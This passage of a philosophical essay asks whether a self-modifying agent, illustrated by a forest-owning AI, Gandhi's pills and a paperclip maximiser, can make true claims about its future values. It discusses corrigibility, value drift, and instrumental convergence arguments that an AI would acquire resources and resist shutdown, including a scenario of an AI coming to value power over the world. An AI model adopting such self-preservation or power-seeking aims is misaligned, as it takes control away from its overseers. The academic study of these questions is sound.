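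The test would exclude a version of the forest owner that stopped caring about the forest because a hacker got into its code. It would include a version that spent years studying lakes and gradually came to prefer them. Because the test doesn't depend on what the agent ends up valuing, it can't make "I value the forest" true by definition, but it also can't guarantee that the statement is true.

### Gandhi and the pills

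A chain of changes can also lead to a version that the original agent would never have accepted, even if each version endorses the next. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) illustrates this with Gandhi. He refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts, because he would still be extremely peaceful and could give the money to charity. Each time he takes a pill, he gets the same offer again.

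Perhaps Gandhi decides that he can safely go down to 95% of his original reluctance, for $5 million. But the Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth pill is already at 95%. He cares a little less about pacifism and is comfortable going down to 90%. If every Gandhi is comfortable losing five points and no more, the process continues until there is no reluctance left, after a hundred pills and $100 million.

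Endorsement is therefore not transitive, because Gandhi at 100% endorses the version at 95%, who endorses the version at 90%, but Gandhi at 100% does not endorse the version at 90%. "The versions I endorse" could thus mean either the versions that the present Gandhi would approve of or the versions he could reach by steps that each version endorses in turn. The first group contains six versions, from 100% down to 95%, all strongly opposed to murder, while the last version in the second group is a murderer.

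Ammann's test doesn't exclude Gandhi either, because he chooses each pill himself and can stop whenever he likes. To call the result illegitimate, we would have to say that he loses the ability to stop once he no longer wants to, but by the same reasoning Daniel has lost the ability to stop loving jazz.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doubts his own word, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as a dividing line because it stands out. He applies the same idea to computer games. A player who plans to stop at midnight can always justify ten more minutes, so he does better to treat midnight as the only limit he has any chance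 of keeping.

The oath or the friend makes the fence work. The Gandhi at 95% would like to cross it and would happily put up a new one at 90%. The generalisation "I will always be strongly opposed to murder" is therefore true because the original Gandhi's standards still govern what later versions do, even though their own standards differ slightly.

Gandhi may not need an oath if he can see far enough ahead. Suppose each Gandhi foresees exactly what later ones will do, and takes a pill only if the whole process will end within five points of where he is now. A Gandhi at 5% or below will go all the way to zero. A Gandhi at 6% sees that one more pill would lead to zero, a loss of six points, so he refuses. Those between 7% and 11% will go down to 6%, because they know the process will stop there. A Gandhi at 12% refuses for the same reason as the one at 6%. The stopping points are multiples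 of six, and the highest one below 100% is 96%.

| | Pills | Final reluctance | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Gandhi looks only at his own next five pills | 100 | 0% | $100 million |
| The original Gandhi swears an oath | 5 | 95% | $5 million |
| Every Gandhi foresees the whole process | 4 | 96% | $4 million |

The slide stops here because Gandhi foresees his successors' choices, an ability that the proof about realistic agents also relied on. But the result is fragile. Suppose that any Gandhi at 9% or below would keep taking pills until he reached zero. The lowest stopping point is then 10%, the others follow at intervals of six percentage points, and one of them is 100%. The original Gandhi now refuses even the first pill, because it would lead him to 94%. His decision depends on what some nearly murderous version of him would do, and he is unlikely to know that precisely, so an oath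 is easier to rely on.

### Basins of attraction

Gandhi's small losses add up because nothing pulls him back towards where he started. In other cases, small departures might correct themselves. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process of change leads to the same end, just as rain that falls anywhere in a valley runs down to the same lake. If such a basin surrounded an agent's values, the agent wouldn't need to get each change exactly right.

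Suppose the forest owner's care for the forest is a number from 0 to 10, and each round of reflection moves it halfway towards 10 if it is above 5, and halfway towards 0 if it is below 5. An agent that starts at 6 goes to 8, then 9, then 9.5, while one that starts at 4 goes to 2, then 1, then 0.5. "I will go on valuing the forest" is true of every later version of the first agent, but soon hardly true of the second. We don't need a refusal rule here, or a definition of which versions count as caring about forests.

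The paperclip machine shows no tendency to want to care more when it reflects, since an agent that cares about something to degree 6 has no obvious reason to want to care to degree 10. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave one possible reason why reflection might improve an agent's values when he discussed corrigible agents, which help their overseers correct them. An agent that simply has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will pass the distortion on. But if it wants to build agents that share the overseer's real preferences, it will want its successors to have a better copy than its own, because it can work out even from a rough copy that the overseer would prefer a better one. All agents that are close enough to corrigible would then converge.

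Wei Dai points out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that this doesn't make the result safe by itself, because the overseer may be wrong too. Overseers may, for example, give a current ideology too much weight or take no interest in arguments against their own moral beliefs. The AI and its overseer could reach the right values together only if there were also a broad basin around the overseer's true values. Dai asks whether there is one and how anyone could find out. His question assumes that people can be wrong about their own values, so it again raises idealisation and the problem of choosing a process.

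One reply to Dai is that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. Good habits of reasoning may be easier to get right than particular values, and someone who has them can notice and fix her own mistakes. If she fixes mistakes faster than she makes new ones, she will converge. This is a reasonable hope, but it requires some standard for what counts as a mistake. Bad reasoning in science leads to failed predictions, but someone whose values drift may notice nothing wrong.

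There may also be more than one basin. Another commentator on the hypothesis expected basins around most good end states, and saw no reason for there to be only one unless someone defined the space of possible agents unnaturally. In the discussion of Dai's question, a participant described how an AI and the people who correct it might change each other over generations. Each step could seem reasonable and cautious at the time, and the process might still settle in any of several stable states, including some that might horrify us even though nobody living in them would object.

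Bad values can also be stable under self-modification. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. The AI has a reason to improve bad predictions about biology, because almost any goal goes better with good predictions, but it has no such reason to change its desire for cheesecakes. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect small early differences to lead such minds to very different ends. An AI might start out with something like curiosity, notice that it can calculate which questions are worth pursuing, and remove the impulse because it lacks the fondness for curiosity that people happen to have.

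The cheesecake AI could truthfully say that all its endorsed versions will value enormous cheesecakes. So an agent that knows which basin it is in and how far it is from the edge can generalise even if there are several basins. This is harder for an agent near a boundary. In the forest owner's case, agents at 5.1 and 4.9 have almost the same values today and would have good reason to say the same things about themselves, but one of them would be wrong about its future. The hypothesis shows how a generalisation over endorsed versions could be true, but it gives us little reason to think it is, because nobody has mapped the basins for human values or for any sophisticated AI.

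### Versions that are still the same agent

The other proposal counts only versions that are still the same agent as the original. If the forest owner sold its hardware and a stranger installed a logging program on it, nobody would say that the forest owner's values had changed. But it is hard to say how much an agent can change before it becomes a different agent.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we care too much about drawing this line. He distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. A person is connected to her earlier self by links such as remembering what she did, carrying out what she intended, or still having the same beliefs and desires. Connectedness comes in degrees, because there can be more or fewer of these links. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so two selves can be continuous even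 if they share no links at all. Strictly speaking, identity is all or nothing, but Parfit thought that connectedness and continuity are what matter in survival, so a person might survive to a greater or lesser degree.

Suppose an agent has ten values, including its care for the forest, and replaces one every year. Each version shares nine values with the version before. After six years it has four of its original values, and after ten it has none. If we look only at values, every version is continuous with the first, so continuity includes versions that don't care about the forest. Connectedness excludes the later versions gradually. The agent at year six is perhaps the original agent to degree 0.4, and a neighbour who wants to know what will happen to the forest now has two uncertain quantities to consider instead of one.

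Parfit's links include memories and intentions as well as values. Steve Petersen, a philosopher who has written about the ethics of very intelligent machines, emphasises shared goals as the link between an agent's successive selves. This suits software better than people, because a program can move to a new machine or run as several copies, so its body and location don't help much in deciding which later program is the same agent. A goal-directed agent would also be inclined to care about whether its successors share its goals. The paperclip machine, for example, would prefer an unrelated agent that makes paperclips to a descendant that has its memories but makes thumbtacks.

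If shared goals are enough to make one agent a later self of another, the boundaries between agents become less sharp. A neighbour who loves the same wood is then to some extent a later self of the forest owner. Petersen welcomes this. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), he argues that a very intelligent machine would see that there are no sharp lines between its own goals and those of others, so reasoning about its own goals could lead it to reason ethically. But the result is awkward for self-attribution, because "I value the forest" is supposed to inform the neighbour about the owner, and it doesn't help her if the versions that count may include herself.

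### Agents that can edit the tests of their own identity

Any account of identity has to be applied by someone. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, asks what happens when an agent can rewrite the tests it would use to recognise itself. People track the identity of ordinary software from outside, through version histories, signed code and institutional records. Human beings have bodies and societies that stay roughly the same while they change their minds. But an agent that can edit its evaluators and its model of itself can also edit the standard for deciding whether a later version is the same agent.

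Perrier represents the agent's operations as linear maps on a space of possible states. U updates the agent, D applies its tests for telling features apart, and R produces its description of itself. A map P picks out the states that have a feature we treat as essential to the agent's identity. Two of these maps commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. The difference UD − DU, written [U, D], measures how far U and D are from commuting, and is zero if they commute.

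For example, suppose U switches the forest owner's concept of a forest from broad to narrow or back, and D keeps only the versions that call the pine plantation a forest. If D is applied first to a version with the broad concept, it keeps that version, and U then makes the concept narrow. If U is applied first, the concept becomes narrow and D discards the version. So U and D don't commute.

Perrier proves that this mismatch generally spreads to the agent's self-description. If R consists only of sums and products of D and parts that commute with U, then

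[U, R] = Σ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ

where the Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on how R is put together. If R applies the tests twice, for example, then [U, R] = [U, D]D + D[U, D]. Every term contains the mismatch between updating and testing, so the total is zero only if the terms happen to cancel or vanish. An agent that describes itself and then carries the description through the update will therefore usually end up with something different from an agent that updates and then describes itself. Our forest owner might record that it owns a forest, change its concept, and find that its new self-description has no forest in it.

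An agent has unconditional identity, in Perrier's terms, if some P commutes with U, D and R, where P is neither zero nor the map that changes nothing. Otherwise its identity depends on an outside frame, which means somebody has to choose which operations to hold fixed. Perrier concludes that agents that rewrite their own tests have this dependent kind of identity, and compares their situation to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") and to Jacques Derrida's view that identity always rests on something whose own stability is deferred.

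The conclusion is stronger than the algebra supports. Let P pick out the forest owner's high-care versions. Switching the concept doesn't affect the agent's care, and the test for plantations doesn't depend on care, so P commutes with both U and D. It also commutes with any R that consists of D and other parts that don't affect care. This agent therefore has unconditional identity by Perrier's definition, even though it rewrites its tests. Perrier accepts that the algebra alone doesn't rule this out, but adds that P must also commute with [U, D] and that most candidates will fail this condition. The added condition excludes no further candidates, because any P that commutes with both U and D also commutes with [U, D], which is UD − DU.

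Perrier's better point is that something has to stay fixed while the rest changes. Either the agent can't modify this part, and so can't modify itself completely, or it can, and the part may change too. A superintelligence that has to adapt in every possible way would be able to modify it. But an agent that can change its care for the forest may still choose never to do so, and then that care still serves as the fixed part. The theorem on realistic agents gives a reason it might make that choice.

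Copying raises a different difficulty because an agent may have more than one candidate successor. Suppose the forest owner splits into two programs, and one keeps its concern for the wood while the other keeps its knowledge of forestry and decides to go into timber. Each may pass a test for being the successor that the original would have recognised. Perrier argues that nothing inside the system determines which one is the successor, so a rule from outside is necessary. "I value the forest" is true of the agent's successor if that rule selects the first program and false if it selects the second, although the same two programs exist in either case.

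### When shared values decide which versions count

Parfit describes someone who uses his values to settle the question in advance. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate, and he means to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her never to revoke it, even if he begs her to in middle age. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing.

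On the young man's view, "I value giving the land to the peasants" is true of every future version of him, because any version without that value isn't him. But his wife will still have to live with the older man in thirty years, and if he wants the land back, it won't comfort her that he doesn't count as a version of the young man.

The forest owner's neighbour is in a similar position. Six of the eight versions produced by the three switches keep the ancient wood. We could define the forest owner so that only those six are the same agent, which would make the generalisation true of all six. But if the eight versions are equally likely, the neighbour still faces a one in four chance that the wood will be sold. The definition only changes our description of the sale from "the agent sells" to "the agent ceases to exist and its replacement sells".

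Any attempt to limit the claim faces a dilemma. If only versions that have the value count, the generalisation is true by definition and uninformative. If versions count for some other reason, such as a continuous history or a freely chosen process, the generalisation is informative but may be false. For example, the agent that replaces one value a year is continuous with its original but eventually stops caring about the forest, and the agent that freely spent years studying lakes may sell the wood to buy a lake.

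Endorsement doesn't belong in the first half, even though an agent judges changes by the values it has, because it can approve of a version that doesn't share those values. The forest owner that became a trader endorsed a version that cared only about money, because the trust would buy ten more woods. So "every version I would endorse values forests" can be false even of an agent that cares only about forests. When it is true, that depends on the agent's circumstances, for example that nobody is offering a better deal to agents that stop caring about forests.

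One could also try to avoid the problem by using many values together. Suppose again that the agent has ten values, and that a version counts as the same agent if it keeps at least seven. If each value may be kept or dropped, there are 1,024 possible versions, of which 176 keep seven or more. Of those 176, 130 (about 74%) keep the care for the forest, compared with half of all 1,024. This looks like a modest success, since no single value is essential and the statement about forests is true of most versions that count.

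However, most of that success comes from the definition. If every version that counts keeps at least seven of the ten values, then the values must survive, on average, in at least 70% of versions, whatever probability we give each version. The definition doesn't determine which values are lost. One agent might give up its care for the forest before anything else, and then every changed version could keep the other nine values, count as the same agent and sell the wood. Another might give up its taste for chess, its loyalty to its old employer and its interest in lakes long before its care for the forest. It would be useful for the second agent to say "I value the forest" about its later selves, because the neighbour couldn't have worked that out from the definition.

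## Generalising about how values change

An agent's values may end up nothing like the ones it started with, even if it changed them in the same way every time. Suppose a voter's politics shift from left to right over thirty years and then halfway back. None of his favourite policies lasts, but he always changes his mind after moving somewhere new and listening to people who disagree with him. A friend who notices this pattern knows something true of him at every age, and won't be surprised if he comes back from a year abroad with new opinions.

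The forest owner could likewise describe how its values develop instead of claiming that its later versions will value forests. To replace "I value the forest", the description would have to have content and be true of the versions the agent may become. It should also be specific to this agent. "My values will change as I learn" has content, because it would be false of an agent with a permanently locked utility function, but it is true of almost anyone who learns.

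### Valuing a way of deciding

A process value is a value about how to make decisions or change one's values, rather than about particular outcomes. In Benson-Tilsen's example, people who value parliamentary government want to debate each new problem, hear different perspectives, try to persuade each other and negotiate a plan they can all follow, under rules about who may speak and who controls what. Someone can want all this without wanting any particular budget or law.

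A process value extends to unforeseen matters because its procedure can take in a new problem and produce a decision. A parliament, for example, can vote on cloning even if none of its founders had heard of it. Afterwards, we could construct a ranking of outcomes that fits all the decisions. Benson-Tilsen thinks that to get the ranking in advance we might have to simulate the debates, and we would also need a language for describing the outcomes. A process value can therefore be quite definite even when the agent doesn't yet know which outcomes it will prefer.

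This helps with the diamond AI, which couldn't use its old value to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. If it also valued asking its designers such questions, "It asks its designers" would be true of each later version, whether or not that version ended up counting carbon-14.

But a procedure can also lose control. If a parliament can't understand a powerful new technology, people who do understand it may gain power at the parliament's expense, and they have no reason to hand it back. The members may not notice, because they can still deal with everything brought before them. The problem is worse if the new technology is a way of thinking. The parliament could try to ban it, but the police would have to know what it looks like and how it affects people's plans, or its users could easily hide it. So the parliament has to understand a way of thinking even to suppress it. Benson-Tilsen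 concludes that other values will take control from any process value that can't absorb new ways of thinking.

The same could happen inside the forest owner. Suppose it puts every question about its land to a panel of three advisers. Part of its mind then becomes very good at finance and arranges loans that the advisers can't understand. The advisers still decide every question that reaches them until a lender gains the right to sell the wood.

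Openness to new thinking is necessary for a process value to last, on this argument, but it isn't sufficient. A parliament may perfectly understand a proposal to abolish elections and vote for it, using the procedure to create a government that no longer follows it. If that government counts as parliamentary because a parliament approved it, a dictatorship could count too, and "we will always be parliamentary" would mean almost nothing. For such a claim to mean more, the agent has to hold part of the procedure fixed, and that part may prevent it from absorbing the next new way of thinking.

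A process value can distinguish an agent from others that settle questions by lot or obey a commander. Suppose the forest owner values giving its neighbours a hearing and a year's notice before it sells any land. Versions that keep the wood and versions that sell it could both hold this value. The neighbour can infer that she will have a year to raise money for the wood or move away, but not that the wood will stand. If this value is part of the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will also have the usual reason to protect it from changes.

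Process values are one kind of metavalue, Benson-Tilsen's term for a value that creates, removes or alters other values. For example, a woman might conclude that God gave her a voice to sing with, and come to value singing. If she interprets her other abilities in the same way, a friend could guess where her next values will come from.

### Old values as special cases of simpler ones

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes another way values might develop. An agent learns to represent its existing values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values, much as physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of relativity. Someone who hates to see a river polluted, a hedge torn out or a whale harpooned may come to think of all three as harm to nature, and of herself as an environmentalist. She will then probably have a view about deep-sea mining, which she had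 never considered before.

Ngo thinks agents have to balance simplicity against conservatism, by which he means preserving their existing values and goals. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which makes welfare the main thing to care about. It gives answers where other moral views are vague, but it conflicts with many ordinary moral judgements, so it mainly attracts people who care much more about simplicity than conservatism.

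Ngo gives no figures for this balance, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the forest owner has separate rules for its wood, its river, its meadow and its owls, and has reached ten firm verdicts about particular cases. It could keep the four rules. It could replace them with "keep as much land wild as possible", which would overturn two of its verdicts. Or it could give up its values altogether, which would overturn all ten. Each rule adds a penalty for complexity, each overturned verdict adds a further penalty, and the agent picks the option with the lowest total.

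| Option | Total if rules and verdicts cost 1 each | Total if rules cost 1 and verdicts 2 | Total if rules cost 9 and verdicts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep four rules | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Adopt one rule | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Give up all values | 10 | 20 | 10 |

An agent with a moderate preference for simplicity systematises its values, one with a weak preference leaves them alone, and one with a very strong preference gives them up. One critic of Ngo's account remarked that the simplest values are no values at all. The generalisation "My values will become simpler but stay recognisable" is therefore true only of agents with a moderate preference for simplicity.

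The old value may not survive even then. One of the two overturned verdicts could be the one about the ancient wood, because an agent that wants as much wild land as possible will sell the wood if the money can protect a larger area elsewhere. Ngo describes a similar case, in which someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

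Ngo is mainly interested in AI systems built from neural networks. During training, a program makes many small adjustments to the strengths of a network's connections to improve the network's performance. This process is known to favour simple solutions, and developers often strengthen the tendency by penalising large connection strengths. Ngo compares value systematisation to "grokking", in which a network seems to have stopped improving on its training examples but, with further training, becomes much better at new ones. Conservatism might come from each adjustment being small. In one of his scenarios, an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources comes to value gaining power over the world, which covers all three. He acknowledges that this is very speculative.

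Self-modification may not change values in the same way. One commenter on Ngo's account thought it described how training changes an agent's values, but not how the agent would change them itself. An AI that suddenly became able to rewrite itself might do so for idiosyncratic reasons, without the safeguards that human minds have. Ngo replied that his account seems to describe how people's values change when they reflect, and asked why it shouldn't apply to AIs. But people can't edit their own brains at will, so their experience is limited evidence about agents that can. Ngo also notes that people vary widely in how much they systematise, and that hardly anyone feels an urge to systematise their taste in food.

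Another critic asked why an agent would want to do this. If it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and W is a simpler value that roughly covers them, it could use W as a shortcut and still check its plans against X, Y and Z. It has no obvious reason to start caring about W instead. Ngo answered that X, Y and Z are often poorly defined. Someone with two moral rules may have no way to decide between them when they conflict, and may not be able to say exactly what counts as a lie. An agent can use a simpler value to settle such questions.

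This gives an agent a reason to extend its values, but the agent won't necessarily simplify them. Other commenters suggested it could follow whichever feeling is stronger at the time, or add an exception for the difficult case. Expert chess players may do something similar, since their rules become more detailed and gain exceptions as they improve.

Ngo also describes an opposite process, value concretisation, in which values become narrower. An AI that has learned to want resources might receive further training in settings where money is the only resource, and end up wanting only money. People who start out wanting to do good in general sometimes end up caring mostly about one cause. If an agent's values may change in either direction, it learns very little from the generalisation that they will become broader or narrower. The agent would have to predict which will happen and when.

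A prediction like this could be quite specific to one agent if it included the agent's current values and how much it cares about simplicity. The forest owner might work out from its concern for the wood, the river, the meadow and the owls that it will probably become a kind of environmentalist. But it needs a list of its present values to do so, which means it needs statements like "I value the forest" as well as a description of how its values change.

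### What nearly every version would want

The agent's versions may converge on the same aims, whatever else they value. Omohundro's 2008 argument about preserving goals was part of a broader claim, summarised in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), that any efficient system with a goal will also try to become more efficient, acquire resources and avoid being destroyed or shut down. Being destroyed would end its progress towards almost any goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would still have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove possible threats.

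Nick Bostrom called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds for the forest owner's three switches. If somebody offers the agent free cash worth 30 points, all eight versions will take it, whatever their care, patience or concept of a forest. But if we add the switch that reverses every choice, the eight reversed versions will turn the money down. Convergence therefore covers a wide range of versions but not every conceivable one.

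The instrumental convergence thesis is also less useful for prediction than it might seem. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines two claims: that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. For example, a pilot's licence would help most people with something they want to do, but most people never try to get one.

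Even if an agent seeks power, we don't know how much it will seek. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that agents converge on power, but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power unless we know its final goals. For example, whether a sawmill or a seed bank gives an agent more power depends on whether it wants to sell timber or restore woodland. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

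Agents may not even converge on preserving their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

### Goals that survive competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) makes a stronger claim, based on the work of the philosopher Nick Land. It argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent, keeping their options open and understanding the world better will have an advantage. After enough competition, the survivors will want intelligence for its own sake.

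The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make a machine kind. It disputes that a mind could keep improving itself indefinitely and still care only about paperclips. Such a mind would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new concepts and refuse changes that would make it more competitive. A rival that wanted only more intelligence would have to do neither. The essay also cites humans as evidence, because our evolved drives for status and exploration have led us to build rockets and study abstract mathematics.

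How much this matters depends on whether a goal uses a fixed share of an agent's resources or a fixed amount. Suppose the forest owner and a rival both start with 100 units of resources, and each doubles whatever it reinvests in every round. The rival reinvests everything. If the forest owner uses 1% of its resources on the wood every round, it will have half as much as the rival after about 69 rounds (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5) and less than 1% as much after 459. But if the wood takes a fixed 1 unit per round, the forest owner will end up with about 98% as much as the rival, which may never be able to push it out with so small a lead.

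A goal that can be postponed needn't put an agent at a disadvantage at first. The essay concedes that a paperclip maximiser could do science and gather computing power "for now" without valuing either for its own sake. It could reinvest everything for millions of years and make its paperclips at the end. The forest owner can't put off protecting an ancient wood for that long. So competition might eliminate concern for forests well before concern for paperclips, which is not the essay's intended conclusion.

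Several critics said the essay attacked a view nobody held. One said that orthogonality concerns the minds that somebody with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and that competition obviously makes some goals more likely than others. This is a fair complaint about the title, but it does not refute the claim about competition, and a self-modifying agent has good reason to care which of its versions are likely to survive.

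Another commenter doubted that intelligence always wins. They argued that ants are very successful because they are so well adapted to their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might similarly outcompete a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

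According to the essay, the strongest objection is that one agent might defeat all its rivals early and then keep a trivial goal forever. The essay's reply is that this agent would still need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. That is probably true, but an agent can use intelligence to stay in control without valuing it for its own sake, just as it can do science "for now".

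One critic also argued that selection isn't always the main influence on an agent's final goals, especially over a limited time or when other powerful optimisers interfere. A self-modifying agent can interfere with its own selection. If the forest owner is secure enough to keep the wood, it can choose successors that value the wood, and competition will have less influence on which versions exist.

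The essay lists several findings that would count against its view, including that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts, and that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that aim for more intelligence. Its case rests mostly on analogies with evolution and human history, so it gives the forest owner little basis for estimating how likely any particular version is.

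### Traits shared with almost every other agent

If every version the forest owner is likely to become would seek money and intelligence, then "I seek money and intelligence" would be a robust generalisation. The neighbour could use it to predict that the owner will usually be willing to bargain, but it would be a poor substitute for "I value the forest".

If the agent wants these things only as means, it doesn't value them, just as the woman visiting her sister didn't value the bus ride. The pi machine and the forest owner may both want electricity, but the machine will use it for arithmetic and the owner will use it to water saplings. Competition might turn some means into ends, as the 2026 essay predicts, and the agent could then truthfully call them values.

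Values that almost all agents share would tell us little about this agent. Suppose a neighbour thinks a wood is equally likely to belong to a nature lover or a timber company. If 96% of nature lovers and 98% of timber companies want money, learning that the owner wants money lowers her probability that it is a nature lover from 50% to 49.5%. But if 80% of nature lovers and only 10% of timber companies would turn down a developer's offer for the wood, seeing the owner turn it down raises that probability to about 89%.

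The shared trait also doesn't help the agent much in choosing between possible versions of itself. Suppose one change would produce a version that keeps the wood and another would produce a version that sells it, and both versions would be equally rich and intelligent. If the agent knew only that its values included wanting money and intelligence, it would have no reason to prefer either version. The trait shouldn't reassure the neighbour either, because an agent that wants more land may want hers.

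A common value can still be a person's own. Almost everyone dislikes pain for its own sake, and a patient who tells her dentist that she does is telling the truth about herself. But the dentist already knew that, and would learn more from hearing that she prefers some pain to an injection.

Even agents that all valued intelligence for its own sake could turn out very different. In the discussion of the 2026 essay, one critic pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, since there is always more mathematics to learn, and more kinds of it. One version of the forest owner might pursue intelligence by studying the fungi under its oaks, and another by studying prime numbers. Both would value intelligence, but only the first would have much reason to keep the forest.

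## Attributing values without a generalisation across versions

Suppose no robust generalisation about the forest owner can be found. Some of the versions it may well become will keep the forest and others will sell it, and nothing informative about its values is true of them all. Saying "I value the forest" could still be worthwhile if the statement doesn't have to cover those versions, or if saying it does more than describe the agent. Otherwise, the agent can accept the argument and stop talking about its values.

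### Valuing the forest now

The simplest way to avoid a claim about later versions is to say "I now value the forest". This still generalises, but only over the choices that one version could face. When its care and patience are both high, the forest owner values the ancient wood at 200 points, so it would refuse offers of 30, 100 or 199 and accept 201. Most of these offers will never come, but the statement has content, because it would be false if the agent would sell for 50.

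The present-tense statement is enough for judging changes and for plans that the agent can finish or secure before it changes. However, it can't be used for long-range prediction, and it is much less useful as an assurance to the neighbour.

In the present-tense response, "now" has to be long enough for the agent to make a decision and carry it out, and its values need to last only that long. When the developer brings a contract, the agent has to read it, weigh the price and refuse, and the weighing achieves nothing if a version with different values makes the final decision. If the agent's values have a 5% chance of changing each day, the chance of a change during an hour's deliberation is only about 0.2%. But an agent whose values changed every few seconds couldn't read the contract and decide on it with the same values.

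According to Callard, another limit is that an agent asking whether one of its values is worth having already holds that value, which biases the answer. It can try to set the value aside. If the forest owner values forests, honesty and its neighbours, it could ask whether someone who valued only honesty and neighbours should value forests too. Even if the answer is no, the forest owner isn't that person, so the answer gives it no reason to stop valuing forests. Its present values can guide a choice about self-modification, but they can't provide an independent check on themselves.

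### Reading aims into past behaviour

Saying that one has a value may help make it true. A man who thinks of himself as a runner may go running in the rain for that reason.

In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), Benson-Tilsen suggests that people acquire many of their values in a similar way. In effect, a person asks what goal she would have been pursuing if her past behaviour had been that of a coherent agent. This agent is fictitious, since her behaviour came from a mixture of reflexes, habits, imitation and earlier goals. But she adopts the goal and pursues it more consistently than before, which gives her new behaviour to interpret.

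This might explain how evolution could produce people who pursue goals, even though it couldn't write concepts like "avoid death" directly into their brains. Built-in tendencies would start the process. For example, infants are especially interested in snakes and spiders but aren't clearly afraid of them, while perhaps 40% of adults say they fear snakes. On Benson-Tilsen's account, a child might interpret her own attention as a sign that these animals matter, guess that they matter because they are dangerous, and come to fear them.

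He offers several other possible cases. People are much more likely to put a big ugly sign in their front yard if someone has first asked them to display a small one with a similar message. They may have concluded from the small sign that they care about the cause. Someone who has sunk money into a project may treat the investment as evidence that the project is worthwhile, and invest more. Helping a person can lead to caring about them. Someone who attends a public reading of the Torah may infer that the group values study, and begin to value it too.

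If this is right, self-attribution can affect choices in a way that a description wouldn't. Suppose the forest owner has refused to sell its wood to the developer and has turned down a job clearing the wood next door for him. Its past behaviour fits both "I value forests" and "I don't deal with developers", so that behaviour doesn't determine how the agent will respond if the developer now offers to plant oaks on a bare field. The agent will accept if it adopts the first interpretation and refuse if it adopts the second.

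But Benson-Tilsen doesn't explain how people choose between interpretations. He points out that a child who stares at snakes could just as well conclude that they are good to eat. Infants are also especially interested in faces, and he asks why they don't grow up to see faces as threats. He wonders what his hypothesis would fail to explain. This is a serious worry, because a hypothesis that fits every outcome makes no predictions.

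Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. People who have done something for a cause sometimes feel free to act against it afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. If they had adopted the cause as their own, they should have become more consistent. The favourable cases also have rival explanations. For example, people may display a value only to impress others. Benson-Tilsen suggests testing this by watching what they do in private, where his hypothesis strongly predicts that they will keep acting on the value and the rival predicts it only weakly.

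His hypothesis doesn't cover every self-fulfilling statement. It excludes cases where someone announces a goal and then gets better at achieving it, because that person already had the goal explicitly. The runner is an example only if he got the idea from noticing that he already ran.

An agent can also interpret its record as fitting a value without adopting that value. Callard argues that concluding you ought to value something isn't the same as valuing it. A feminist may realise that her other values commit her to caring about some form of activism, yet remain indifferent to it. The forest owner might likewise see that its record would make sense if it loved forests, and still not love them.

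### Avowal and aspiration

The philosopher Richard Moran describes a more direct connection between speaking about an attitude and having it. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he distinguishes avowing an attitude from attributing it to yourself on the evidence. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not about your own past behaviour. You answer by making up your mind about whether it will rain, and your avowal expresses that commitment. A patient might accept her therapist's evidence that she resents her brother but be unable to avow the resentment, because when she thinks about him she finds nothing to resent.

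Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Back at the table, the gambler could treat his resolution as a psychological fact and ask how likely he is to keep it, and his record would give him little confidence. But whether he keeps it is up to him, so he can't settle the question just by predicting what he will do.

If "I value the forest" is an avowal, step 1 of the argument is wrong. The agent has considered the forest, judged it worth protecting and committed itself to that judgement, rather than generalising about its choices. If a later version sells the forest, it has gone back on that commitment, but the avowal wasn't a false prediction.

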